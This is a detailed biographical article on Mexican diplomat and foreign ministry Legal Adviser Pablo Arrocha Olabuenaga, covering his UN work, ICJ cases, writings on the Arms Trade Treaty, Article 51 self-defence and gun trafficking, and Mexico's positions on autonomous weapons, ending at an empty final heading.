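# Pablo Arrocha Olabuenaga: career of a Mexican diplomat and foreign ministry legal adviser

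## Training, posts and dates in official biographies and UN records

Pablo Adrián Arrocha Olabuenaga is a Mexican diplomat and specialist in public international law. He has spoken for Mexico at the United Nations in New York and served as Legal Adviser (*consultor jurídico*) of the foreign ministry, the Secretaría de Relaciones Exteriores (SRE). He has also published articles in his own name on the arms trade and the law of self-defence. His legal career is relevant to the debate over autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Governments, including Mexico's, argue largely about whether the existing law of armed conflict is enough to govern these weapons and whether states need a new treaty. Arrocha has worked in the offices where the foreign ministry forms its legal positions.

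### The offices and the committees

Mexico's Legal Adviser heads the foreign ministry's legal office, the Consultoría Jurídica. The ministry's internal regulations, SRE's *Reglamento Interior de la Secretaría de Relaciones Exteriores*, list that office alongside the four undersecretariats among the units that assist the minister. The most public part of the job is litigation. Juan Manuel Gómez-Robledo was the ministry's legal counsel from 2000 to 2004. In that role he was Mexico's Agent, or appointed representative, at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court in The Hague that decides disputes between states, according to a biography on the US law and security website Just Security, *Ambassador Juan Manuel Gómez-Robledo Verduzco*. He also appeared for Mexico before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

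A legal adviser at a Permanent Mission, a country's standing delegation to the UN, has a smaller office and a different routine, mostly committee meetings and draft resolutions. According to the UN staff biography *Alejandro Sousa*, Sousa held this post at Mexico's mission in New York and was its delegate to the Sixth Committee from the 67th to the 69th General Assembly, or autumn 2012 to summer 2015. Sousa then joined the staff of the Assembly's next president, with a portfolio that included the law of the sea, international courts, humanitarian law and counter-terrorism. Arrocha also spoke on counter-terrorism, though the biography does not name Sousa's successor at the mission.

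The Sixth Committee is the General Assembly's legal committee. It handles matters such as treaty practice and international crimes, and it debates the work of the International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts rules for states to consider. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, including resolutions on the arms trade and autonomous weapons. The division is less clear in practice, because a disarmament text can depend on a point of law. A mission's lawyer may well advise on such a text while a colleague reads out the statement, and only the colleague's name then appears in the meeting record.

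### Law degree, book and first ministry post

The earliest firm evidence of Arrocha Olabuenaga's training is the author's note in his article *Caso Medellín vs. Texas. Comentarios al fallo de la Suprema Corte* (2009), written for a yearbook of international law. The note lists a law degree from the law faculty of the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México (UNAM). It does not give the year of the degree, but he had it by 21 July 2008, when the yearbook received the manuscript.

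The article concerns José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas. Police arrested him in June 1993 for the murder of two teenage girls and read him his rights, but did not tell him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, as the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required. In 2004 the ICJ ruled in *Avena*, a case Mexico had brought for Medellín and about fifty others, that the United States had broken the convention and must provide "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. On 25 March 2008 the US Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the memorandum bound Texas courts without legislation, and Texas set his execution for 5 August.

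Arrocha criticises the Supreme Court's decision, but in his reading the ICJ could not have annulled the trials and should not have. Annulment would have made it a court of third instance and intruded on the American legal order. The missing consular notice may also have deprived one defendant of his defence but made no difference to another. A court that reviewed a case properly and found no real harm could leave the death sentence standing. Arrocha objects to the rule of procedural default, under which a defendant who fails to raise a claim at the right moment loses it for good, because a prisoner whom nobody has told about his consular rights cannot raise them in time. He also notes that the ICJ did not accept clemency as a substitute for review, since clemency is at the executive's discretion.

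His book, *La Corte Internacional de Justicia vs el Consejo de Seguridad*, is also about the reach of an international court, in this case the ICJ's power to review decisions of the UN Security Council. He presented it in Guadalajara on 20 August 2015, at an international law workshop that the ministry ran with the local university. According to the university's report of the event, *Presentan el libro “La Corte Internacional de Justicia vs el Consejo de Seguridad”* (Aceves, 2015), he told law students that the book should help them see what would happen if either body exceeded its powers.

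That short report identifies him as an adviser in the ministry's Undersecretariat for Multilateral Affairs and Human Rights on that day, but doesn't say when he started or left the post. Gómez-Robledo ran the undersecretariat until September 2015, so Arrocha was then working under the man who had argued *Avena* for Mexico and whose account of the case he had recommended to readers in 2008. Aceves also calls him *maestro*, the usual Mexican style for someone with a master's degree. The report gives neither a university nor a field, and the 2008 note mentions only his first degree. If *maestro* has its usual meaning here, he may have taken the master's in the seven years between the note and the report, but the note could also have left it out.

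The date Arrocha entered the foreign service is unconfirmed. Sousa's UN biography gives 2005 as Sousa's entry date, but the short biography that accompanies Arrocha's articles, Just Security's *Pablo Arrocha Olabuenaga*, calls him a diplomat without giving a date. His 2015 post as adviser does not settle the question either, because a ministry can employ advisers who are not career diplomats.

The same biography lists him as an affiliate of the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict, a research programme on the law that governs war. The page is undated and gives no start date for the affiliation. It does not mention a Harvard degree. He has also kept a tie with UNAM through the *Anuario Mexicano de Derecho Internacional*, the yearbook that published his *Medellín* article and has listed him on the board that reviews its submissions.

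### Speaking for Mexico in New York

He spoke for Mexico at UN headquarters on 12 February 2016, addressing the General Assembly in a debate on the UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, according to the organisation's catalogue of its own records (UN Digital Library, 2016). Together with the Guadalajara report, this puts his first known appearance in New York within six months of the adviser's post. He may have moved there between the two dates, but governments also send officials from the capital to speak at the UN, and the catalogue entry does not show where he lived or what post he held.

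Two later entries place him in the Sixth Committee. According to the UN Digital Library (2020), he spoke on 19 October 2020 on strengthening and promoting the international treaty framework, an agenda item much of which concerns how states register their treaties with the UN and how the UN publishes them.

The other entry in the UN Digital Library (2023) records his speech of 11 April 2023 on crimes against humanity. Genocide has had its own convention since 1948, and the Geneva Conventions cover grave breaches of the laws of war, but no general treaty obliges states to prevent and punish crimes against humanity. The International Law Commission finished draft articles for one in 2019. The committee met in April 2023 to discuss their substance, after several years in which it had done little more than take note of them.

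None of the three catalogue entries lists a title or diplomatic rank for Arrocha Olabuenaga. Their subjects (counter-terrorism, treaty practice and international crimes) closely fit the work of a mission's legal adviser, but any Mexican delegate with a legal brief would be expected to cover them too. The records are therefore evidence of a long association with the UN in New York, from 2016 to at least 2023, but not of the exact dates of a posting.

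### Legal Adviser, and the cases with Ecuador

Alejandro Celorio Alcántara was Legal Adviser before Arrocha, and court papers show him in the post during Mexico's dispute with Ecuador in 2024. Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador with two convictions for corruption, had entered the Mexican embassy in Quito on 17 December 2023. Ecuadorian authorities entered the embassy to arrest him on 5 April 2024, and Mexico broke off diplomatic relations the next day. In its application to the ICJ of 11 April, Mexico (2024) complained that Ecuador had breached the inviolability of the Mexican mission, and designated Celorio, as Legal Adviser, to represent it.

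Mexico also asked for provisional measures, which are orders to protect a party's rights while a case is under way. The delegation list in the ICJ's *Public sitting held on Wednesday 1 May 2024, at 10 a.m* (2024) names Celorio as Agent. The Co-Agents are Carmen Moreno Toscano, the ambassador in The Hague, and Miguel Ángel Reyes Moncayo, a deputy legal adviser. The list includes nine more lawyers and officials, but not Arrocha.

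Ecuador's representatives told the judges that the hearing was pointless because their government had promised in writing on 9 April, and again to the Court ten days later, to protect the embassy and let Mexico clear it. They said nobody had a reason to go back in, since Glas was no longer inside. They also argued that Mexico had skipped a step that the Pact of Bogotá, a Latin American treaty on settling disputes, requires before a state may go to court. On 23 May the judges declined to order any measures, as the ICJ's *The Court finds that the circumstances do not require the exercise* (2024) announced. The Mexican government still called this a victory, arguing that Ecuador had bound itself to do what Mexico wanted. Mexico News Daily's *ICJ rules against Mexico’s request for protection at embassy in Ecuador* still identifies Celorio as legal adviser.

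Ecuador had meanwhile brought its own case on 29 April. The ICJ (2024), in a procedural order of 19 July, summarised the case as concerning Mexico's conduct towards Glas between his arrival at the embassy and the night of his arrest. At the May hearing, Ecuador's Agent, Andrés Terán Parral, described that conduct as an abuse of asylum and an interference in Ecuador's internal affairs.

In a second order of the same day, issued in Mexico's case, the ICJ (2024) reports that Mexico's Agent met the Court's president on 25 June and said that "her Government" would like nine to twelve months to prepare its first written pleading. The Agent at that meeting was therefore a woman, not Celorio or Arrocha, but the order does not name her. Moreno Toscano, already a Co-Agent, is an obvious candidate. The order does not show whether Celorio had left the ministry by then or a colleague was standing in for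 him.

Arrocha appears as Legal Adviser before the end of 2024. Arrocha Olabuenaga (2025) identifies himself as Legal Adviser in his account of the ICJ's climate hearings, *Intervención de México ante la Corte Internacional de Justicia sobre las obligaciones*, and dates Mexico's participation to 9–13 December 2024. The handover thus falls between 23 May and mid-December 2024. No source gives the exact day or rules out someone else holding the office in between.

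Arrocha's role in the Ecuador cases after he took office is unconfirmed. Gómez-Robledo and Celorio both acted as Agent while they ran the legal office, so Arrocha would be a natural choice, but the June 2024 meeting suggests that the head of the office is not always the Agent.

### The climate hearings and the years since

His work as Legal Adviser is best documented in the climate proceedings at the ICJ. In March 2023, the General Assembly asked the court for an advisory opinion on states' obligations under international law concerning climate change. Such an opinion, unlike a judgment, does not bind states. Ninety-six states and eleven international organisations took part in the proceedings. Arrocha was the last of Mexico's four speakers and addressed the consequences when a state fails to meet its obligations.

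He argued for Mexico that the general rules on state responsibility apply because the climate treaties neither contradict nor exclude them. Some governments had argued that the treaties form a special regime that displaces the general law. A state is responsible for its own acts and omissions, he said, and can also be responsible for failing to use due diligence in regulating and supervising private companies, which cause much of the damage. Any party to the climate treaties may bring a complaint, even if it has suffered no special harm, because every party has an interest in compliance. Where many countries have contributed to the damage, a claim can be brought against several of them in proportion. He conceded that it is hard to tie particular emissions to particular harms, and asked the judges to help develop ways of proving the connection, partly by using information from civil society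 groups.

The ICJ gave its opinion on 23 July 2025. Arrocha's account lists five points on which, in his view, the Court took up Mexico's arguments. Three match his own part of the statement: that the general rules on state responsibility apply alongside the treaties, that the protection of human rights is linked to the climate, and that a breach of climate obligations can make a state internationally responsible. The proceedings had more than a hundred participants, many of them making similar points, so the overlap does not show whose argument persuaded the judges. The list omits Mexico's request, made by a colleague of Arrocha's, that the Court treat the duties under the Paris Agreement as obligations of result, which a state meets only by achieving the outcome.

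The yearbook received Arrocha's article on 15 August 2025, and he signed it with a ministry address. In it, he calls one member of the 2024 team the "then" head of her section at the embassy but does not use "then" for his own title, which suggests that he was still Legal Adviser that summer.

On 1 April 2026, President Claudia Sheinbaum chose Roberto Velasco, the undersecretary for North America, as foreign minister after Juan Ramón de la Fuente asked to step down for health reasons, AP (2026) reported. The Senate ratified the appointment on 8 April, according to LatinNews' *MEXICO* (2026). It is unclear whether Arrocha stayed on as Legal Adviser under Velasco, since a new minister may replace the Legal Adviser. Just Security says that Arrocha "currently" holds the post, but its page is undated and may predate the change of minister.

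## His signed articles on the arms trade, self-defence and firearms

Arrocha has written for Just Security since at least 2019, mostly about matters he was also handling for Mexico. According to Just Security, all the views are his own. But in 2025 the Mexican government cited one of his articles in an official statement of its legal position, and in March 2026, as Legal Adviser, he told readers in another what the government would do next.

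### The Arms Trade Treaty

The earliest diplomatic work he describes is on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for international transfers of conventional arms. In *Why the Arms Trade Treaty Matters*, a 2019 article for Just Security, he recalls serving in Mexico's delegation from the talks on General Assembly resolution 64/48 in 2009 until the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2013. This work began six years before he took up his post as adviser in 2015. He doesn't claim a leading part. Roberto Dondisch was Mexico's chief negotiator, and the international lawyer Alejandro Rodiles credits Gómez-Robledo with a leading role in *La quinta participación de México en el Consejo de Seguridad* (Rodiles, 2025).

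Before the treaty, Arrocha writes, more international laws covered the trade in bananas than the trade in arms. In 1997 a group of Nobel peace laureates, including Óscar Arias of Costa Rica and Desmond Tutu, launched a code of conduct on arms transfers, and Costa Rica's mission later took the idea to the UN. A group of government experts studied whether a treaty was feasible in 2008, and a working group open to all members followed in 2009. A preparatory committee then met in 2010 and 2011 and agreed that the negotiating conference could adopt a text only by consensus.

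The consensus rule stopped the treaty twice. At the first conference, in 2012, the United States and Russia said they were not ready to accept the draft from the Argentine chair, Roberto García Moritán. The General Assembly convened a second conference under Peter Woolcott of Australia. This time both countries went along with the text, but Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked it on the last day, 28 March 2013. Its supporters then turned to the General Assembly, which could decide by vote. Sixty-four states, including Mexico and the United States, sponsored the resolution. On 2 April the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions and only Syria, Iran and North Korea against.

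Mexico wanted the treaty because its criminal gangs use smuggled guns, mostly from the US. The talks coincided with the scandal over Operation Fast and Furious, in which the Phoenix office of the ATF, the US firearms agency, allowed illegal gun sales in the hope of tracing buyers linked to Mexican cartels. Arrocha nonetheless remembers the Mexican and US delegations as close, and says they worked through serious differences together.

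On 26 April 2019 President Donald Trump announced that he would revoke the US signature of the Arms Trade Treaty. He told the National Rifle Association, the gun owners' lobby, that he would never let "foreign bureaucrats" trample on their Second Amendment rights. Gun-rights groups worried that the treaty, which encourages governments to record the end users of imported weapons, could lead to a register of gun owners. The White House added that the treaty did little about irresponsible sales while Russia and China stayed outside it, and that other states could start amending it in 2020.

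Arrocha answers the Second Amendment claim thoroughly, calling it "simply not true" because the treaty's preamble reaffirms each state's right to regulate arms within its own territory and no article covers domestic sales. He also explains that signing commits a state to little. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory that has not ratified must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end even that duty by making clear that it will not join. The US government sent the UN such a notice in July 2019. But if signing had so little legal effect, so did withdrawing the signature. That leaves his political argument that the world's largest arms exporter should at least not undermine the treaty. He does not answer the point about Russia and China. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia has not joined.

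He reassured American gun owners that the treaty leaves domestic sales alone, but this also limited what it could do for Mexico. Many of the guns that reach the cartels are first bought from retailers in the United States. The treaty cannot stop those sales, and Mexico went to court over them.

### The gun-maker suit and Advisory Opinion 30

Arrocha describes the litigation in *Firearms Trafficking Comes to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, a March 2026 article for Just Security in which he identifies himself as the serving Legal Adviser. He writes that Mexico has only one legal gun shop, which the army owns. The Small Arms Survey estimates that civilians nevertheless hold almost 17 million firearms. Of 25,884 guns seized in Mexico and traced in 2024, the ATF linked 18,249, or 70.5 per cent, to the United States. Arrocha gives this as the share of all seized firearms, but it covers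 only the traced ones, which may not be typical. He cites estimates ranging from 135,000 to 730,000 for the number of firearms smuggled each year.

Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a distributor in a federal court in Boston for $10 billion. Its main obstacle was the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which shields the industry from most civil suits over crimes that others commit with its products. Mexico relied on the act's exception for companies that knowingly break the laws on gun sales, arguing that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers.

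On 5 June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had made no plausible argument that the companies had knowingly helped traffickers, as Whitehurst (2025) reported in *Supreme Court tosses Mexico’s $10 billion lawsuit*. The complaint was weak because it was so broad. Kagan described it as accusing every maker of helping "some number of unidentified rogue dealers", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Mexico’s Gun Lawsuit*. In the Asser Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court rules for gun companies, but legal pathways remain open* (2025), researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz still thinks the suit changed the debate on corporate responsibility for wrongful arms sales.

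Arrocha quotes a line more favourable to Mexico from the ruling, in which the justices had "little doubt" that some such sales take place and that the manufacturers know it. This supports Mexico on the facts, but Mexico lost because knowing about a crime is not the same as helping to commit it. Its other suit, against five gun shops in Tucson, Arizona, is still going. In March 2026 it was in discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence.

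In 2022, Mexico had also asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on what responsibility gun companies bear when their negligent business practices lead to human rights violations, and on what states must do to give the victims access to justice. The court received 64 written submissions. By Arrocha's count, 62 supported Mexico. The other two came from the US government and the National Shooting Sports Foundation, an American trade association.

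In Advisory Opinion 30, issued on 5 March 2026, the court held that states owe a duty of due diligence, which means they must cause no harm themselves and take reasonable steps to prevent others from causing it. They must have weapons marked and traced, and cooperate with one another. They must also ensure that private companies act to avoid or reduce the risk that their business leads to human rights violations. Where a failure of due diligence has contributed to harm, victims must have an effective remedy in court, across borders if necessary. Arrocha considers the part on companies the real advance in the law, and contrasts the duty to provide remedies with the immunity that gun companies have in the United States.

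He writes that the court "validated" the arguments in Mexico's lawsuits, but he is legal adviser to the government that requested the opinion, so his reading is an interested party's. The opinion rests on human rights law, whereas the Boston case was decided under an American statute. The United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, and the judge in Tucson does not have to follow the opinion. Its more immediate effect may be on Latin American governments, including Mexico's, because the duties to trace weapons and supervise companies apply to them too.

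### Article 51 and the silence of states

Arrocha's other main subject, the law of self-defence, also concerns Mexico's relations with the United States. On 31 October 2018 Trump tweeted that Mexican soldiers "were unable, or unwilling to stop Caravan", meaning a group of migrants heading for the border. Because the words resemble a legal justification for war, Arrocha opens with them in *An Insider’s View of the Life-Cycle of Self-Defense Reports*, published by Just Security on 2 April 2019.

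The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures, and requires the state to report its action to the Council immediately. Arrocha writes that since 2014 at least thirteen states have sent such reports about operations against armed groups in a country that had not consented, most of them against Islamic State in Syria. The United States, Canada, Turkey and Australia argued that Syria was "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from its territory. Germany and Belgium avoided the phrase and wrote that Syria lacked effective control of the area.

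Arrocha objects that Article 51 contains no such standard. He also denies that the standard has become customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law permits or requires it. Few states have invoked the standard, and they have not done so consistently. But the International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that states accept it as law, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Arrocha thinks most states were not in a position to react, because they could hardly find the reports.

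He wrote this after more than three years as a delegation's legal adviser. The UN does not circulate Article 51 reports to all its members, and the Council's website had no link to them. To find one in the UN's document system, a delegate needs to know its symbol, its title or the state concerned, which are given in the report itself. The *Repertoire*, the official record of the Council's practice, was two years behind. A subscription service emails each day's documents but lists them by symbol alone, and many have titles that reveal only the sender and date, so a delegate would have to open every document every day. He found that the best method was to ask colleagues for copies.

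This is good evidence that the system works badly, but it does not fully answer the argument from silence. The commission's commentary, which Arrocha quotes, adds that a state can be assumed to know about a practice that has had enough publicity. The bombing of Syria was in the news for years, so even a small mission, which could easily miss a letter, would have known about it. Arrocha's argument is stronger where states did object. In October 2018 the 33 countries of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States expressed concern about the growing number of reports and called for an open debate. Arrocha notes that such objections are easy to overlook because delegates make them in speeches on other subjects, some available only in Spanish.

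Governments that accept the standard also rely on Article 51, which requires an armed attack on a UN member but does not specify that the attacker must be a state. They argue that a country attacked from across a border keeps its right to defend itself when the neighbouring government cannot or will not act, because that government's failure makes force necessary. The United States also cited Iraq's request for help, which made the campaign in Syria a case of collective self-defence. In November 2015, after the Paris attacks, the Security Council called on states to take "all necessary measures" against Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. Rodiles points out that the resolution did not authorise force in the usual way, so one can read it as approval of a very broad right of self-defence. He thinks that reading dangerous, but it gives the wider view support beyond a few letters.

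### The Charter committee and the meeting of 2021

From 2018, Mexico's proposed remedy was a discussion open to every UN member in the Special Committee on the Charter, a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. It submitted a working paper in February 2020. Arrocha explains the plan in *The Time has Come to Have a Conversation at the U.N*, his 2020 follow-up for Just Security. States would answer a questionnaire on how they interpret Article 51, how they understand silence and how to make the reports easier to find. Mexico sought only an exchange of views, not guidelines or recommendations to the Council. Arrocha reported that many states were in favour but others doubted that this was the right committee.

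One of their arguments, according to Rodiles, was that the subject belonged to the Security Council. Mexico took an elected seat there in January 2021 and raised the subject at an Arria-formula meeting on 24 February. These informal meetings, which began with the Venezuelan ambassador Diego Arria in 1992, let a Council member bring up a subject outside the formal agenda and invite outsiders. The meeting was open to all UN members, but those outside the Council could speak only if time allowed, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Article 51 of the UN Charter* (2021), published beforehand. Mexico's ambassador, Juan Ramón de la Fuente, chaired it, and Naz Modirzadeh, who directs the Harvard programme with which Arrocha is affiliated, gave the opening briefing.

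Thirty-three states besides Mexico spoke. Mexico's summary in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico* (Permanent Mission of Mexico to the United Nations, 2021) records agreement on procedure but none on substance. All the participants were open to making the reports easier to find, and most thought that silence should not count as consent. In *Statement by Ambassador Byrne Nason at Arria-formula meeting on Article 51*, Ireland's ambassador confirmed the problem and added a cause that Arrocha had not listed, which is that states do not always mention Article 51 in their letters, making them hard for UN staff to classify.

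Australia supported a broad version of the standard. Austria would allow force only if the attacks crossed a border and the host state harboured the group, substantially supported it or had lost control of the territory. China insisted on the host's consent, and Mexico rejected the standard outright. The think tank Security Council Report sets out these positions in *The United Nations in Hindsight*, a 2025 article for Just Security, and says "many participants" supported the standard. Mexico describes the supporters as a handful of states. Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* recounts that, a day after the meeting, the United States bombed facilities in Syria that Iraqi militias were using.

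The committee proposal has stalled because the Charter committee works by consensus, and each year a few states keep the subject off its agenda. According to the Permanent Mission of Mexico to the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 10 January 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), all of these states have invoked the "unwilling or unable" standard, and the deadlock has kept the committee from adopting a complete report for three years in a row. Mexico submitted a new version in February 2025. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty got around a similar blockage by calling a vote in the General Assembly, but a vote cannot make reluctant governments explain their views.

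Mexico sent its full legal position to all UN members in the January 2025 letters. The position paper cites Arrocha's 2019 article on the difficulty of finding reports and counts at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021, some of them unrelated to the disputed standard. In *Documento de posición de México*, a commentary in the UNAM yearbook, Arrocha Olabuenaga (2025) says that his legal office and the mission in New York wrote the paper together, with support from the Harvard programme. He says Mexico wanted its position on file before Trump returned to office. Ten days after the date of the letters, Trump signed an order on designating cartels as terrorist organisations, which Arrocha sees as possible groundwork for the use of force.

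His tone had hardened by 2025. He had called the standard "highly questionable" in 2019, but he now called it a ruse and argued that self-defence covers only attacks by a state or by groups whose acts are legally attributable to one. He also claimed that the states blocking the proposal had only one motive, to keep the practice obscure and unpunished. That is too strong, since he had reported in 2020 that some governments had doubts about the forum. His concern about the region proved well founded, however. The Just Security article on Article 51 reports that, after a US strike on a boat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025, Trump told Congress that some states there were unable or unwilling to deal with threats from their territory.

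Rodiles calls Arrocha the main promoter of the initiative and counts the 2021 meeting among the successes of Mexico's Council term. He also finds the policy inconsistent, because in 2022 Mexico helped create UN sanctions against a Haitian gang leader and his allies, although it had good reason to keep the Council's coercive powers away from organised crime. He similarly criticises a meeting Mexico held in August 2021 on masculinity and violent extremism, which in his view widened a counter-terrorism agenda that was already too broad. Arrocha published an article on the meeting's subject in Just Security the same month.

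### Other articles for Just Security

Arrocha wrote about the use of force again in December 2019, in *The Specter of Interventionism is Haunting Latin America*, for Just Security. Several countries in the Americas had just revived the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual defence pact, over the crisis in Venezuela, and he feared that they were preparing a legal case for invasion. Juan Guaidó, whom they recognised as president, could ask for help against Nicolás Maduro, and the treaty lists armed force among the measures its members may agree on. Arrocha acknowledged that the Lima Group, made up mostly of Latin American governments, had expressly ruled out force.

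He also wrote with de la Fuente about access to medicines during the pandemic, Mexico's priorities for the Security Council and Mexico's peace initiative for Ukraine. None of the articles identified as his is about autonomous weapons or any other new military technology.

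## Autonomous weapons in Mexican and UN documents, and his connection with them

Arrocha has no statement on autonomous weapons in the public record, either for Mexico or in his own name. Mexico has spoken on the subject at many meetings, but the records rarely name its delegates. His connection is through his post as legal adviser, because much of the debate concerns legal questions on which a foreign ministry would consult its lawyers.

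### Unnamed speakers

The meeting that would have suited him best was the General Assembly's informal consultations on autonomous weapons, held at UN headquarters in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, when he had been Legal Adviser for at least five months. The Assembly had called them partly for countries that do not attend the regular talks in Geneva. At least 96 states took part, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025). Mexico spoke in five sessions, one on a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General and the others on legal, security, technological and ethical questions. The speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) identifies Mexico's speaker each time only as "Mr.", who could have been Arrocha or any other man in the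 delegation. The UN disarmament office's page for the meeting, UNODA (2025), has no text from Mexico.

The Geneva records do not name Mexico's speakers either. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) groups Chile, Brazil and Mexico together on 2 December 2021, with another unnamed man speaking for Mexico. In a session of September 2026, the chair gave the floor to "the distinguished representative of Mexico".

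On 26 September 2025, Arrocha spoke publicly as Legal Adviser about a new convention on crimes against humanity, not autonomous weapons. He joined the event by video from New York, where he was attending the General Assembly's high-level week. His remarks, *The road towards a new Convention on Crimes Against Humanity* (2025), continue his 2023 work in the Sixth Committee.

The closest thing to a link is Arrocha's affiliation with Harvard's armed-conflict programme. Its research director, Dustin Lewis, spoke on 9 and 10 April 2026 at a regional consultation at the foreign ministry in Mexico City, organised by the Mexican government and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The consultation covered how the law of war applies to digital technology, and one of Lewis's talks was about checking the legality of digital capabilities (Harvard Law School Program on International Law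 and Armed Conflict, 2026). It was part of an international project that Mexico co-chairs with Ghana, Luxembourg and Switzerland, according to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Arrocha may well have been involved in the meeting, since the ministry and the programme had already worked together on Mexico's self-defence paper. But Harvard's account does not mention him, and the meeting was about cyber operations and data, not weapons that choose their own targets.

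It is also unclear which Mexican office leads on autonomous weapons. The Permanent Mission in New York issued the 2025 statement to the First Committee, and the expert talks take place in Geneva, where Mexico has a separate mission. None of Mexico's texts identifies the office in Mexico City that drafted it or shows whether the Legal Adviser approved it. Arrocha did name the offices responsible for the self-defence paper.

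### The legal questions

Nobody disputes that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must call off an attack that turns out to break these rules. Rodríguez (2025) notes in *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial y la responsabilidad de los Estados* that this law is the basic legal framework when there are no special rules.

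Governments disagree about what these duties require of the person who activates the weapon. An artillery officer chooses a particular target and knows roughly where the shell will land, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon may choose only a type of target, an area and a length of time. The software picks the specific target later, perhaps after civilians have moved into the area. No existing rule sets a maximum area or running time, or how closely a person must supervise the weapon.

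Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Mexico has joined, also requires a state to determine, before using a new weapon, whether the law would forbid it in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. Software makes the review harder, because an update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it.

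Mexico's delegate raised these problems in Geneva on 2 September 2026, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *6th Meeting* (2026). The delegate supported the draft's language on legal reviews but shared Belgium's concern about the word "substantial", which apparently described the changes that would require a new review. Under that threshold, a series of small updates could change a weapon considerably without another review. The delegate also wanted tests in realistic simulations, arguing that algorithmic bias and the limits of a system's understanding call for conditions as unpredictable as combat. These demands are sensible, but each government would still judge its own weapons.

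Criminal responsibility may be the hardest legal problem. Ramírez García de León (2021) examines it in *Requirement of Mens Rea for War Crimes*, an article in the UNAM yearbook. *Mens rea* is the mental state that a crime requires, which under the statute of the International Criminal Court is usually intent and knowledge. If a weapon kills civilians in a way that neither the operator nor the commander expected, a prosecutor may be unable to prove either. The programmer is even further removed from the deaths and may have finished work years earlier.

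Holding the state responsible is easier, because a state answers for what its armed forces do and nobody has to be convicted first. Arrocha relied on the general rules of state responsibility in the climate case at the ICJ, though he has not publicly applied them to weapons. Those rules would not close the gap in criminal law, since a state can owe compensation without any individual being punished. The victims may also have no court in which to claim that compensation.

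### What Mexico wants

Mexico has long favoured a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it joined Brazil and Chile in a working paper on the elements of a legally binding instrument. In February 2023, at a conference in Costa Rica, representatives of 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent treaty negotiations, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023). Mexico also co-sponsored the General Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions on the subject and endorsed the final report of Austria's 2024 conference in Vienna.

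The fullest statement of its views is Mexico's *Contribución de México al informe del Secretario General*, a 2025 submission for a UN report on military AI. It argues that responsibility for the use of force must never pass to a machine. People who are answerable in law must decide whether to deploy, activate or override a weapon. Mexico would ban any system that

- cannot tell military targets from civilians,
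- cannot apply the rule of proportionality to civilian harm,
- has no means of cancelling an attack that proves improper, or
- causes unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury.

It also wants a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control" over critical functions, with arrangements for monitoring and accountability.

The four bans add less than they seem to, because each is close to a rule that already binds the attacker. They are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The law requires commanders, not weapons, to judge proportionality. Neither a homing missile nor a rifle can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so the second ban, read literally, would outlaw most of the world's weapons. It might even favour a machine able to make that judgement by itself, which Mexico opposes. The ban is presumably meant to cover weapons that leave nobody in a position to make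 the judgement. A treaty would have to specify this, and the requirement of human control covers such weapons more clearly than the ban does.

The bans also do not cover autonomous weapons designed to attack people, as opposed to vehicles or missiles. The ICRC has recommended prohibiting such weapons outright since 2021. Mexico supports the ICRC's call for negotiations, but its own list of bans is narrower.

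Mexico sees uses for military AI in peacekeeping, disaster relief and logistics, and accepts that it could make command decisions more efficient as long as people keep control. On border security, it acknowledges that AI can improve monitoring but warns against automated decisions that perpetuate discrimination. It is also concerned about armed groups acquiring the technology, understandably, since cartels in Mexico have dropped explosives from drones.

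Several governments, led by the United States, have endorsed principles for the "responsible" military use of AI. In one passage, Mexico states that, without clear international law, the word "responsible" must not be read as tacit acceptance of autonomous military capabilities. Arrocha has argued for years that silence should not count as consent to a legal claim. The similarity is not evidence that he wrote the passage, because any legal office routinely guards against implied consent.

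The submission also asks governments not to discuss autonomous weapons separately from other military AI. At the First Committee's 2025 session, Mexico (2025) warned that AI could make decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, a possibility it described as previously unimaginable. But military AI includes everything from supply planning to nuclear command, so a negotiation on all of it would probably take even longer than one on autonomous weapons alone.

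### The draft text and its opponents

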